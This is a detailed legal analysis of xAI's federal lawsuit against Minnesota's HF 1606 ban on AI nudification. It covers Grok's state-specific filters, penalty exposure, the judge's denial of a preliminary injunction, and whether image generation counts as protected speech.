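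HF 1606 covers the inner thigh and the buttocks, so an edit that realistically puts a clothed woman into a bikini can violate it. Many of those edits became illegal in Minnesota on August 1. Read literally, the January promise should have applied there from that date without any further decision by xAI.

The company instead presented the restrictions as a burden imposed by the new law. Its complaint listed satirical images and restored or animated family photographs among the things Minnesotans would lose, according to MPR News (2026). The declaration xAI filed with its motion, by a witness named Naser, suggested a less drastic loss. It described an image-editing feature that xAI could switch off selectively. Ellison's lawyers relied on this in both of their briefs. On July 31, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office argued that if xAI could adjust its tool to avoid violations, any financial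 harm from the law looked minor.

By the time Judge Frank ruled on September 4, xAI had changed Grok for Minnesota users. Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, reported that the company said it had disabled nudification in the state and added Minnesota-specific restrictions to Grok Imagine. xAI also reported an increase of more than 10 percent in the moderation of image-editing prompts from Minnesota users. Ticong dates the changes only to the weeks after the law took effect. These accounts come from xAI, which had a reason to describe the changes as substantial because it was asking the court to recognize them as an injury.

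The increase in moderation is hard to interpret. If Grok's filters had previously stopped 50 of every 1,000 editing prompts from Minnesotans, they would now stop about 55 after a 10 percent increase, or about 150 after an increase of 10 percentage points. xAI would need to explain which it meant before anyone could judge how much people had lost. It would also need to show what was in the additional prompts. If they were attempts to undress classmates that the old filters had missed, the law was working as intended, but xAI had a better argument that the ban was keeping people from making lawful images if the prompts were requests to restore a grandfather's beach photograph.

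Judging by the number, image editing seems to have continued in Minnesota, since xAI could hardly report more moderation of prompts it no longer accepted. If so, the restrictions were narrower than readers of the complaint would have expected, and the company had found a way to keep most of the tool running.

xAI's account is somewhat awkward because its rules already forbade users everywhere to nudify real people. If it had fully enforced them, it would have had little nudification left to disable. Most likely, the company made its filters stricter in Minnesota and accepted more mistaken refusals there. It could presumably have done the same in Wisconsin. It made the change only where it faced penalties, which supports Ellison's view that a company's own policy is a weak substitute for a law. xAI could reply, though, that the stricter filters also block images nobody should object to.

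A restriction based on the user's location also protects a somewhat different group than the legislators had in mind. The Minnesota settings should stop a man in Minneapolis from using Grok to undress a photo of a woman in Oregon, but they would not stop a man in Oregon from doing the same to a woman in Minneapolis. HF 1606 does not say where the user has to be, so the Minneapolis woman could at least try to hold xAI responsible for the image. xAI would answer that a state law does not apply to a picture that a company made in one state for a customer in another, and it might well be right. Until a court decides, xAI's restrictions reduce its exposure under the law but do not remove it.

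From August 1, HF 1606 also applied to any rival image generator that would nudify a picture for a Minnesotan, whereas Ticong describes a similar problem as one that rivals could face if more states pass their own rules. Each company had to choose between making a separate version for Minnesota, tightening its filters everywhere, and risking a lawsuit.

### The enforcement record

Ellison's office announced no enforcement action under HF 1606, and mentioned no private suit under it, in its statements on July 31, August 18 or September 4. MPR News reported on September 4 that officials could now seek fines, but named no company that had faced one. In its August 14 brief, Ellison's office called xAI's case a "pre-enforcement" challenge and noted that the company did not allege that the state had applied the law to it unconstitutionally. This is consistent with the state having taken no action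 against xAI in the law's first two weeks.

The lawsuits the office cited, in California, Arkansas and Britain, all began before August 1, so none could have relied on HF 1606.

This is decent evidence that Ellison brought no public case in August. It is weaker evidence that no private plaintiff sued, because private plaintiffs can sue without involving his office. Ellison could also have sent a company demands for information without announcing it.

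It would not be surprising if nobody had sued, because a woman has to discover the image before she can do anything, and that can take a long time. The August brief quotes a statement by Mallory Jones that RAINN had given to legislators. A man had used AI to make sexual images from her Instagram photographs and posted them on several pornography sites. She didn't find out for more than seven months. Someone targeted this way on August 10 might not learn of it until the following March. She would then have to show which tool made the image and that it did so after the law took effect.

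Ellison may also have had a tactical reason to wait. His lawyers were telling Judge Frank that xAI faced no imminent harm, and a penalty suit in August would have given the company proof that it did. If xAI really had disabled nudification in Minnesota, he may have had no violation to pursue.

### Could the state seek penalties later for August images?

Suppose Grok nudified a Minnesota woman's photograph on August 10, 2026, and the courts finally upheld the law in 2028. Ellison would then have a straightforward argument for collecting a penalty. The ban was in force on August 10, no court order protected xAI, and a later injunction stops him from suing only while it lasts. Minnesota law treats repealed statutes similarly. Under section 645.35, someone who incurs a penalty under a law still owes it after the legislature repeals that law.

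The best-known case about penalties for conduct during a lawsuit, *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), differs slightly from X.AI's because the challenger had obtained a preliminary injunction. MITE, a company planning a takeover bid, made its offer after a court blocked an Illinois law regulating such bids. Illinois intended to seek penalties for that offer if it won on appeal. The Supreme Court held the law unconstitutional, so it did not have to decide whether the injunction would have protected MITE permanently, and the justices who discussed the question disagreed. Justice John Paul Stevens thought a preliminary injunction gives no immunity from later penalties. Justice Thurgood Marshall, joined by Justice William Brennan, would have treated such an injunction as permanent protection unless the court that issued it specified otherwise, because few people will rely on an injunction if they may be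 punished once it ends.

That disagreement matters for images made after October 2, when xAI had an injunction to rely on. It would also have mattered in August if Judge Frank had granted the TRO, because xAI could have left its features on under the court's protection and still not known whether it would owe penalties two years later. *Edgar* gives xAI little help with the August images because even Marshall's view depends on an injunction being in force at the time, and there was none.

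xAI's better authority is older. In *Oklahoma Operating Co. v. Love* (1920), a laundry company challenged limits on its prices that it could test only by breaking them and risking heavy fines. Justice Louis Brandeis, writing for the Supreme Court, said that even if the limits turned out to be valid, the trial court should block the penalties that had built up during the lawsuit, provided that the company had reasonable grounds for its challenge. xAI could argue that a business facing up to $500,000 per image deserves the same protection while it litigates a serious constitutional question.

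But unlike the laundry, xAI never had to break the law to test it, because it could have sued in May. In *Wadley Southern Railway v. Georgia* (1915), the Supreme Court allowed Georgia to penalize a railroad that had a chance to contest an official order in court and disobeyed it instead. xAI falls between the two companies. It sued before the ban took effect, but too late to get a full ruling first, and a judge who applied *Love* would probably want to know why. The court denied xAI a TRO because of that delay, which could count against the company again. xAI would have a more sympathetic case if the only August images were ones that got past its new Minnesota restrictions.

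An order against Ellison does not stop private plaintiffs, such as the woman in the August photograph, from suing. *Love* concerned public penalties, so xAI would have to persuade a court to extend it to private damages. Texas addressed a related argument in its abortion law, which barred providers from defending themselves by citing a court decision that a higher court later overturned. HF 1606 has no such clause, so Minnesota's judges would have to decide whether to allow that defense.

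If the courts instead strike the law down, xAI should owe nothing for August, because an unconstitutional statute cannot support a penalty. A U.S. Supreme Court ruling would settle the matter for everyone. A final judgment from a lower federal court would protect xAI from Ellison, but it would not bind Minnesota's state courts, where the woman in the photograph could still argue that the law is valid.

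## How did the judge weigh the harms once he had heard full argument?

Judge Frank heard both sides in court on August 19 and denied the preliminary injunction in a 14-page order on September 4. He found that xAI had not shown that it faced irreparable harm, and that suspending the law would hurt the public far more than enforcing it would hurt the company. He did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026).

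### The August 19 hearing

Robert Dunn argued for xAI and Assistant Attorney General Janine Kimble for the state. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban* cites a Courthouse News Service report for what they told the judge.

Dunn's main complaint was that the law is too broad. "The state would punish xAI for allowing a user to nudify themselves," he said. He suggested that legislators could rewrite the law around consent and distribution and add a "safe harbor" for companies that act in good faith. These points mostly concern whether the law is constitutional, but they also bear on harm because Grok's blocking of lawful pictures is one of the losses xAI wanted the judge to prevent.

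Kimble talked mostly about timing. She argued that a company's terms of service are not enough because "the repercussions only happen after the fact." Someone has to see the image, report it and locate it, and the user who made it has to be within reach of a court. She added that xAI was still reporting tens of thousands of users who create such images.

xAI had presented those reports as a point in its favor. In a July suit against a user in South Carolina, the company said that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, resulting in at least 244 arrests, according to Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on*. The company can fairly call this vigilance, and the state can fairly ask why so many users got far enough to need reporting. The totals don't reveal how often Grok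 had already made the image.

The day before the hearing, the U.S. Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets it comment on a case without joining it. The department said it shared Minnesota's goal but argued that the state's law reaches further than federal law, and it warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. xAI could then cite a public interest besides free speech. Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*, called the ruling a defeat for the department as well, although the department had taken no side on the injunction.

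Reporters also tested Grok around the time of the hearing. They gave it a photograph that another free app had nudified for them in April, and Grok refused, replying that the request had not passed moderation. FOX 9's *Musk vs. Minnesota on nudification law* reported that other easy-to-find sites still produced explicit images. xAI's lawyers said the company was operating within the law for now. One refused photograph is weak evidence, but it fits xAI's account of stricter filters in Minnesota. It also shows a difficulty in xAI's case, because the company had less reason to fear a penalty soon if Grok was complying.

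### What xAI said it would lose

The most striking harm xAI described was the size of the possible penalties. According to TechSpot, the company wrote in its complaint that a business whose users generated 100,000 nudified images would owe $50 billion, at $500,000 per image.

The multiplication is right, but it assumes the maximum penalty for every image. It also assumes that the company's filters would fail 100,000 times, although xAI told the court that its protections were "rigorous." A total that large is unlikely unless the protections are weaker than xAI claimed, in which case the state has good reason to worry about the images.

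xAI has a better version of the argument. Even a small chance of a $500,000 penalty may be too much to risk on a single request, so a cautious company will refuse many lawful pictures in order to avoid a few unlawful ones. But then the injury is mainly the loss of those lawful pictures, and the penalties are only its cause.

xAI also said that changing Grok could cost it money and users. In its August brief, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office replied that financial loss is not irreparable, and cited a 1983 Arkansas decision that this is so "even where substantial." Ellison's lawyers repeated their July point that xAI could adjust its tool, and added that the company's single declaration gave no concrete evidence of how much it would lose. The Eighth Circuit requires harm that is "certain and great," and the state's lawyers contrasted xAI's claims with recent Minnesota cases about detainees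 whom officials had hurriedly moved to distant states, often with no way to reach their families or lawyers.

A financial loss is usually reparable because the winner can collect damages from the loser. That reasoning is weaker here because xAI is suing a state official in his official capacity, and the Eleventh Amendment generally prevents federal courts from awarding damages against a state. If xAI lost subscribers in August because of a law the courts later struck down, it could probably never recover the money from Minnesota. In *Iowa Utilities Board v. FCC* (1996), the Eighth Circuit treated the threat of unrecoverable economic loss as irreparable harm.

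Even under that precedent, xAI would have had to prove that it would lose something. According to Ticong, the judge found that the company had not shown its feared losses were likely to happen soon. That finding does not depend on whether Minnesota could repay the money. He also relied on the company's delay in suing, more firmly than he had in July.

The judge also took into account the changes xAI had already made to Grok. xAI cited its Minnesota restrictions as proof of injury, but they also reduced its risk of a penalty, and the image editor evidently still worked. A judge could reasonably conclude from this that the company's business faced no emergency. It would be a mistake to reason the same way about speech, because readers lose an article when a newspaper drops it to avoid a fine.

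### When is lost speech irreparable?

xAI's best chance of showing irreparable harm was its claim of lost speech, because of the Supreme Court's decision in *Elrod v. Burns* (1976). In that case, a newly elected Democratic sheriff in Cook County, Illinois, was dismissing Republican employees who would not support his party or find a sponsor in it. The trial judge refused the employees a preliminary injunction because he saw no irreparable injury. Justice William Brennan, speaking for three of the five justices who sided with the employees, wrote that losing First Amendment freedoms "for even minimal periods of time, unquestionably constitutes irreparable injury." Damages can't restore a week of political freedom the way they can replace a week's pay. A majority of the Court repeated Brennan's sentence in 2020, when it blocked New York's pandemic limits on attendance at religious services.

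Some of the employees in *Elrod* had kept their jobs by agreeing to support the Democrats, and Brennan still considered them injured. xAI had also given in to protect itself, so it could argue that its compliance was part of the harm.

On a broad reading of *Elrod*, a challenger who shows that a law probably violates the First Amendment has also shown irreparable harm. The full Eighth Circuit came close to saying so in *Minnesota Citizens Concerned for Life v. Swanson* (2012), a challenge to Minnesota's reporting rules for political spending. It wrote that once a plaintiff has shown a likely violation of free speech, the other requirements for an injunction are "generally deemed to have been satisfied."

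More recent decisions by three-judge panels of the same court are stricter. Ellison's lawyers cited *Hotchkiss v. Cedar Rapids Community School District* (2024) for the rule that even someone with a First Amendment claim must clearly show that irreparable harm is likely. They also cited *Maixner v. Eidsness*, which was worse for xAI because the plaintiffs there lost their injunction even though the trial judge thought they would probably win.

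*Elrod* and *Maixner* are consistent. *Elrod* concerns which injuries count as irreparable, while *Maixner* is about proving that the injury will happen. In *Elrod*, the employees could show that the sheriff had threatened their jobs or pushed them into supporting his party. If a Minnesotan had sworn that Grok refused to restore a photograph of his grandfather at the beach, and xAI had shown that its new Minnesota settings caused the refusal, the judge would have had a specific loss of expression to consider. A general warning that the law could suppress satire is much weaker evidence of harm.

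*Maixner* is harder to square with *Swanson*, under which a likely violation is generally enough to justify an injunction, and a panel cannot overrule the full court. The word "generally" leaves some room for exceptions, but a lawyer for xAI could fairly argue that *Maixner* made the exception into the rule.

Judge Frank's approach fits the stricter cases. AI Challenge Watch's summary of the order notes that he found no irreparable harm without discussing xAI's likelihood of success. If he had applied the presumption from *Swanson*, he would normally have had to examine the First Amendment claim first, because a likely violation could have established the harm. A Minnesota trial judge had good reason to be cautious about that presumption in September 2026, since *Maixner* had rejected a similar one.

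xAI faced a further difficulty with *Elrod*. The state argued that any lost speech belonged to Grok's users, so the company could not claim it as an injury of its own.

### The evidence of harm to the public

The three women who testified to legislators in February described injuries that money would not easily repair. Molly Kelly's doctors worried about her pregnancy, and she stopped going to work because she did not know where the images were. The man who made them had been her husband's best friend for 20 years. Jessica Guistolise was afraid to leave her house for weeks. She said she would have to tell prospective employers about the images because they might find them. Megan Hurley had never taken or exchanged nude photographs, but she expected convincing fakes of herself to stay online forever.

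On that last point, the judge wrote that in many cases such images do remain online forever. He also noted in his ruling the financial and psychological harm to the people in them, MPR News reported.

Material from the February hearing suggested these cases were not rare. According to RAINN, more than 24 million people used nudification apps in one month, and sixteen such websites had 200 million visits in the first half of 2024. Other documents described boys in several states making fake nude pictures of their classmates, and a Minnesota school employee whom federal prosecutors charged with using AI to make abusive images of children in his care.

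This is strong evidence about nudification, but much of it is not about Grok. Guistolise learned of the images in June 2024, about a year before xAI released Grok Imagine, and the same man had targeted the other two women. To show the harm a tool like Grok can do, the judge relied on the study of 11 days of image editing that RAINN had described to legislators in March.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk's social media company X had sued in 2023, published that study in January 2026 as *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children*. Its researchers classified a random sample of 20,000 images from the about 4.6 million that Grok had made on X after the launch of a one-click editing feature. About 65 percent of the sample was photorealistic and sexualized, which scales up to the 3 million images in RAINN's letter, or 190 a minute.

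A random sample of 20,000 is large enough to make the 65 percent figure fairly precise. The estimate of 23,000 images of children is less precise because it is based on only about 100 images in the sample. Chance alone could easily move it by a fifth in either direction, to somewhere between about 18,000 and 28,000.

More importantly, the researchers counted images of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualized, a much wider category than nudity. They did not establish whether each picture began as a photograph of a real person or whether that person had agreed to it, and HF 1606 covers only pictures of identifiable people. The sample also came from users around the world, before xAI tightened its rules in January. The study therefore can't show how many illegal images Grok would have made in Minnesota that fall if the judge had granted the injunction.

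Judge Frank seems not to have explored these limits. In the passage that Klasfeld quotes, he repeated the figures from RAINN's letter but wrote that the study "found" them, whereas RAINN's counsel had said the researchers "estimated" them. He also referred only to "a social media site," although Ellison's office names Grok in its statement on the ruling. But his point did not require precise numbers, because even if only one in ten of those images was a nudified picture of a real person, Grok still made 300,000 of them in 11 days.

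The study also makes xAI's $50 billion example seem less far-fetched. Grok made sexualized images at a rate of 190 a minute, which adds up to 100,000 in less than nine hours. Not all of them would have violated HF 1606, but a failure on that scale could expose xAI to enormous penalties and would also hurt many people.

### Why the balance tipped "steeply"

Judge Frank found that the balance of harms and the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State," as the Minnesota Attorney General's Office quoted him. He reached this view "without hesitation," according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*.

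The judge cited the nearly unanimous vote for the ban and the "undisputed harm" from nudification technology. He also accepted the argument about timing that Kimble had made at the hearing. He wrote that the legislature acted against the tools because "curtailing user violations after harmful images are circulated is not enough." The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove an image after someone flags it, and by then other people may have copied it. Kelly went further, telling FOX 9 that the harm begins when someone creates the image, before anyone shares it.

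The balance of harms was so lopsided partly because the judge had already found that xAI had not shown it was likely to suffer irreparable harm. That left little to weigh on xAI's side, so almost any serious harm to the public would have outweighed it.

But the judge may have read xAI's concession too broadly. He wrote that the company did not dispute the state's interest in curbing the "generation" of these images. In the sentence Ellison's lawyers quoted from xAI's memorandum, the company accepted an interest in preventing people from disseminating fake nude images of others without their consent. HF 1606 also covers images that nobody shares and images to which the person agreed. Unless xAI conceded more elsewhere, it accepted the state's interest in preventing only part of what the law prohibits.

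The harm the judge described was also broader than the harm xAI's requested order could have caused. The order would have protected only xAI, so the relevant harm was the additional images Grok would make if the company did not have to fear a penalty suit from the state. There could still have been many such images, because xAI had attributed its Minnesota restrictions to the law and would probably have loosened some of them after a win. But that harm is smaller than the "flood of sexualized images" from nudification technology as a whole, and nobody gave the judge an estimate of it.

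### Why the judge did not reach the constitutional question

Judge Frank could stop his analysis once he had found no irreparable harm. Under *Rounds*, a judge must find likely success before granting an injunction against a statute, but a judge who refuses one doesn't have to predict the outcome of the case. Courts also try not to decide constitutional questions before they have to, and he had only about two weeks between the hearing and his ruling.

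The judge called the constitutional issues "complex" and promised them "full consideration," according to Gizmodo. He expected to rule on them soon because the state had filed a motion on the day of the hearing to dismiss the lawsuit. A week later, the two sides jointly asked him to postpone arguments on that motion until he had decided on the injunction, and he agreed on September 1.

The judge made no finding about the case's merit and said only that he might later consider a permanent injunction, though Gizmodo inferred that the case "apparently has enough merit to continue." xAI had to keep complying with the law or risk penalties, and after weeks of argument no judge had yet said whether the law was likely to survive. The company filed a notice of appeal the same day.

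### Can a judge weigh the harms without considering the merits?

xAI can object that a state has no legitimate interest in enforcing an unconstitutional law. If HF 1606 is invalid, Ellison loses nothing he was entitled to when a court stops him from using it. If it is valid, an injunction prevents him from protecting people as the legislature intended. A judge therefore needs at least a rough view of the law's validity before he can say how much the state would lose. Judge Frank gave weight to the legislature's vote without asking whether the legislature had the power to pass the law.

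Some of the cases the state cited support this objection. Ellison's lawyers quoted Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote in *Maryland v. King* (2012) that a state suffers "a form of irreparable injury" whenever a court blocks its statutes. But Roberts wrote that after finding a fair prospect that Maryland would win. The lawyers also cited *Pavek v. Donald J. Trump for President* (2020), in which the Eighth Circuit said that upholding state laws serves the public interest when they "appear harmonious with the Constitution." They told Judge Frank that Minnesota's interest was especially strong because xAI was unlikely to succeed, but he could not rely on that reason without deciding whether it was true.

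The state has a good answer, because the people in the pictures are harmed whether or not the law is valid. A woman whose colleague nudifies her photograph suffers just as much if a court later strikes down HF 1606. That harm is a better reason for the judge's ruling than the legislature's vote is.

This answer is incomplete, however, because the First Amendment sometimes prevents a state from remedying a real injury. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the father of a dead Marine sued protesters who had picketed near his son's funeral with hateful signs. The Supreme Court accepted that the protesters had added to his grief but held that he could not recover damages. Nudified images may well have a much weaker claim to protection than those signs, but a judge has to consider the merits to decide whether they do and how many lawful pictures the ban also prevents.

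The reasons Judge Frank gave for refusing the injunction would be the same whether he privately thought the law had a 90 percent chance of being struck down or a 10 percent chance. The refusal would be easy to defend at 10 percent, but at 90 percent it would probably have left an invalid restriction on speech in place for a year or more. It is therefore hard to see how he could be confident that the balance of harms heavily favored one side.

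The objection is weaker against the judge's other ground, that xAI had failed to prove irreparable harm. Under *Maixner*, that failure was enough to defeat the motion regardless of the balance of harms. The ruling therefore depended heavily on whether the Eighth Circuit would apply that rule to a company that had already restricted its product because of the law.

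## Does the free-speech claim belong to xAI or to its users?

The district court has not ruled on this question. Ellison's lawyers and xAI argued it over the summer as part of likelihood of success, the factor Judge Frank did not address, and Ellison's motion to dismiss raises it again. Gizmodo quoted the judge as writing that the motion puts the constitutional issues "front and center." The appeals court's October 2 order was a single sentence without reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), so it doesn't answer the question either.

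Ellison argues in his motion to dismiss that xAI may not assert the rights of Grok's users, and that the company has no free-speech right of its own at stake because supplying a tool is not speaking (MLex, *xAI can't sue Minnesota over nude deepfake ban on behalf of users*, 2026). If he wins on both points, xAI's First Amendment case fails before any judge considers whether the ban is too broad.

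### Can xAI sue for its users?

A plaintiff ordinarily has to rely on its own rights. The usual test for exceptions comes from *Powers v. Ohio* (1991), in which a white defendant objected that prosecutors had kept Black people off his jury. The Supreme Court let him raise the excluded jurors' rights because he met three conditions:

1. He had suffered an injury of his own.
2. He had a close relationship to the people whose rights he asserted.
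3. Something hindered those people from protecting their rights themselves.

In its August brief, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office focused on the second and third conditions. The state's lawyers argued that nothing stops Grok users from suing, and that xAI's interests conflict with its users' because the company forbids what the law forbids. xAI bans people who use Grok to nudify others and has sued its own users. The lawyers also quoted a share-sale filing in which SpaceX, xAI's owner, warned investors that outsiders might use its AI for harmful purposes it could not control.

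That last piece of evidence is weak, because banks also warn investors about fraud by customers, and that doesn't make a bank and its depositors adversaries. The point about hindrance is stronger but not decisive. In *Powers* the Court thought an excluded juror was unlikely to sue because a lawsuit would cost a lot and win little, and much the same is true of a Minnesotan who wants one joke picture of a governor.

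xAI's main reply is that it doesn't have to pass this test, because it is bringing a facial overbreadth challenge. Courts relax the rule for such challenges because people who fear a penalty tend to keep quiet rather than sue, and their silence would protect a bad law from review. HF 1606 fits that rationale in an unusual way. Grok's users have no penalty to fear, since the law doesn't punish them. They lose pictures only because xAI, which does face penalties, makes Grok refuse their requests.

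The leading case on the exception is *Secretary of State of Maryland v. Joseph H. Munson Co.* (1984). Munson was a commercial fundraiser, and Maryland had barred charities from spending more than a quarter of what they raised on fundraising. Although the speech in question was the charities' appeals for money, the Supreme Court let Munson challenge the law because it expected the company to argue the case vigorously enough.

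Ellison's lawyers accept that the exception exists. Citing *Munson* and a 2005 case from the federal court in Minnesota, they argue that to use it, a company must show that the activity it wants to protect is "at the heart of" its own injury and that its interests are consistent with those of the people it speaks for. They say xAI fails both requirements, again because it bans and punishes users who nudify people.

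This argument depends on which users the judge has in mind. xAI plainly doesn't speak for users who make fake nudes of classmates, but an overbreadth claim concerns other people, whose lawful pictures the ban also prevents. xAI told the court in its July motion that the law "punishes a large amount of innocuous and protected speech," according to MLex's *xAI seeks preliminary injunction against enforcement of Minnesota ban on 'nudification'* (2026). Gizmodo reported that one example in xAI's complaint was a generated picture of the politicians JB Pritzker and Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers. xAI wants to let people make that picture and some of its users want to make it, so their interests coincide in that case.

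The interests of xAI and its users coincide only where the law forbids more than the company's own rules do. The law probably goes well beyond those rules for images of swimwear and bare-chested men, because its list of intimate parts is broad. The difference is much smaller for an adult who wants to nudify her own photograph. Unless xAI's rule against nudifying real people has an exception for those who consent, the company would be defending her right to make a picture that it would refuse to make.

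The state also denies that HF 1606 covers xAI's pictures of politicians. If the state is right, users whose interests match xAI's lose little under the law, and the users who do lose something are mostly people xAI would ban. A judge therefore can't fully settle who may bring the claim before deciding what the law covers.

Older cases about sellers favor xAI. In *Virginia v. American Booksellers Association* (1988), booksellers challenged a state law against displaying sexual material where children could look at it. The Supreme Court let them assert the rights of book buyers, partly because the law targeted the shops directly and they would have to pay to comply or risk prosecution. A bookseller can refuse to stock some titles and still assert the rights of people who buy the others. There seems to be little reason to treat an AI company that bans some requests less favorably.

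A recent AI case also helps xAI, although Ellison's lawyers cited it for a different point. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the mother of a 14-year-old who had killed himself sued the maker of the chatbots he had been talking to. Judge Anne Conway, of a federal court in Florida, held that the company could assert its users' right to receive what the chatbots produced, which is roughly what Ellison says xAI can't do. Another district judge's ruling does not bind Judge Frank, however, and Character Technologies was defending itself in a damages suit, whereas xAI sued to stop a law.

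This looks like the weaker of the state's two threshold arguments. It would be stronger if xAI sought only the freedom to produce realistic nudes.

### Is providing an image generator speech?

If xAI can't assert its users' free-speech rights, it must assert its own. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office started from the rule that a First Amendment claim requires speech or expressive conduct by the person claiming it. It then quoted xAI's own court papers, in which the company calls Grok Imagine a "tool" and a "product" and describes its output as pictures "that users create." The office argued that, by this description, xAI is only supplying equipment, even though its users may be speaking.

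xAI has a reason to describe its product this way. If Grok's pictures were the company's own expression, xAI would find it harder to tell the courts in Arkansas and California that the users were to blame for them. Musk has taken a similar line in public. When an account friendly to him wrote that criticizing Grok was "like blaming a pen for writing something bad," he answered that people who used it to make illegal content would suffer the consequences, according to Gizmodo. If Grok really is like a pen, though, the person holding it is the one who speaks, and that is Ellison's argument.

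The state's description also creates a problem for the state. Its lawyers quoted *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019) to argue that tools are not themselves content. In that case, a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected a website because its users had written the harmful posts. The brief also asserts that helping users generate content is "all that Grok Imagine does." xAI could repeat that sentence to seek Section 230's protection the next time someone sues it over a picture.

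### The decryption and gun cases

The state relies heavily on decisions about software that performs a function. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a hacker magazine had posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, and the federal appeals court in New York upheld an order against posting it. The court reasoned that the order targeted the program's ability to make a computer decrypt a film, and that this ability "is not speech."

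In *Green v. Department of Justice* (2024), a security researcher and an inventor challenged the federal ban on bypassing copyright locks and on dealing in the means to do so. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected their challenge. It compared such dealing to selling lock picks for breaking into bookstores, which is clearly different from reading the books. Ellison's lawyers also cited *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, a 2026 appeals court decision on files for 3D-printing guns, for the point that the code in those files was not expressive.

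*Corley* supports the state less than the quotation suggests. The same court held that computer code can be speech, and it reviewed the order under the First Amendment, applying intermediate scrutiny. The decision helps Ellison argue for a less demanding test, but it doesn't support his claim that xAI has no First Amendment interest at all.

All three cases also differ from xAI's in what the software does. A gun file produces a gun. A decryption program opens a film that somebody else made, and the ban on such programs applies whether the film is a cartoon, a war documentary or pornography. Grok Imagine produces new pictures, and HF 1606 applies to only some of them, depending on what they show. The lock-pick comparison doesn't fit, because a ban on lock picks doesn't depend on the content of what they open.

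The state cited a closer decision, about features that change what users post. It came from California litigation over young people's addiction to social media, where the judge distinguished a tool that lets users "manipulate content" from "the content itself." The state also cited a Minnesota trial court's March 2026 ruling that a suit over TikTok's addictive features concerned conduct, not speech. Both are trial-level decisions in suits about how a product harms people. They show that a company doesn't escape regulation just because people communicate through its product, a point xAI has little need to dispute.

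### xAI's cases on the means of speaking

xAI replied with decisions that treat a restriction on the means of speaking as a restriction on speech. The best known is another dispute with Minnesota. The state had put a special tax on the paper and ink that publications used and exempted the first $100,000 worth each year, so that only a handful of large publications paid it. In *Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck the tax down. Ink expresses nothing while it is in the barrel, but the tax fell on the press alone and on only a few members of it.

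xAI also cited *Murdock v. Pennsylvania* (1943), which concerned a license fee for religious canvassers, and *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), on limits to political spending. Ellison's lawyers answered that all of these cases were about people who were themselves speaking. The newspaper bought the ink and printed its own articles with it. xAI is more like the company that sold the ink.

This is a fair distinction, and xAI's cases don't fully answer it. They show that a state can violate the First Amendment by burdening a tool, but not that the right belongs to the toolmaker. To bring the claim, xAI has to rely again on *Munson* and the bookseller cases. The state's two arguments are therefore less independent than they appear in its brief. If xAI may assert its users' rights, it matters little whether the company is also speaking, because the restricted speech is the users'.

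Eighth Circuit precedent supports xAI on whether making a picture is speech. In *Ness v. City of Bloomington* (2021), a woman wanted to film in a Minnesota city park to document a dispute over how a mosque and its school used the park, but a city ordinance barred people from photographing children in parks without a parent's permission. The court held that taking photographs and videos is a stage in the process of speaking and so has First Amendment protection. A joke picture of a governor made with Grok contributes to public debate, even though typing a request takes less effort than filming.

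The state's brief argues that Grok Imagine is mere equipment with no part in communication, but a footnote weakens that argument. xAI had argued that the state's interest in stopping people from making a nudified picture differs from its interest in stopping them from spreading it. Ellison's lawyers replied in the footnote that Grok does spread the picture, because it delivers it to the user who asked for it. That makes sense as a point about harm. But if delivering a picture to a user counts as dissemination, it is hard to maintain that Grok Imagine has no part in communication.

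### Is what an AI produces speech?

Courts have said little directly about this question. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" at that stage of the case to hold that the chatbots' output was speech. The state cited her decision to show that an AI application can be subject to ordinary product liability law even though its characters talk to people. But she left open the possibility that the output could be speech, and a chatbot that converses with people differs from a generator that draws what a person describes.

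Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a related doubt in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media companies select posts. She wrote in a separate opinion that a platform's choices can be protected expression, but that the connection to any human being's speech may be too thin if the owners hand the decisions to an AI. This doubt applies with some force to xAI, which doesn't know what Grok will draw next, but less to the user, who asked for the picture and usually knows what it should show.

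Laws against spreading AI-made fakes raise less doubt about who is speaking. Levy and Ortutay's *xAI sues Minnesota over law banning AI ‘nudification’ tech* (2026) reports that California lost a free-speech case over its election deepfake law, while Minnesota's has survived so far. Minnesota's law survived the *Kohls* appeal because of delay, so that ruling does not support the state on the speech question. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, said of the Minnesota law that deepfakes are speech even when an AI generates them, in MPR News' *Elon Musk's social media platform X sues Minnesota over political deepfake ban* (2025).

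HF 1606 is harder to classify because it targets the provider of the technology rather than the user who asks for the picture or the person who spreads it. Jeff Kosseff, who writes about speech and technology law, called the law unusual in MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) for targeting providers and ignoring whether the person in the picture consented. He also wrote in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* (2026) that the dispute may soon clarify some of the First Amendment's limits on regulating AI.

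### How the answer sets the test

If HF 1606 restricts no speech, the First Amendment doesn't apply and the state needs only a rational reason for the law, which it clearly has. If the law burdens speech for reasons unrelated to content, a court applies intermediate scrutiny, and the state must show that the law serves a substantial interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. If the law restricts pictures because of what they show, a court applies strict scrutiny, and the state must prove that it chose the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest. States usually lose under strict scrutiny.

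Ellison's lawyers say the law regulates function, meaning "whether a technical tool can have a certain feature." They point out that xAI can switch the feature off selectively. That alone proves little about whether the feature is speech, since a newspaper's cartoons are speech even though the newspaper could drop them.

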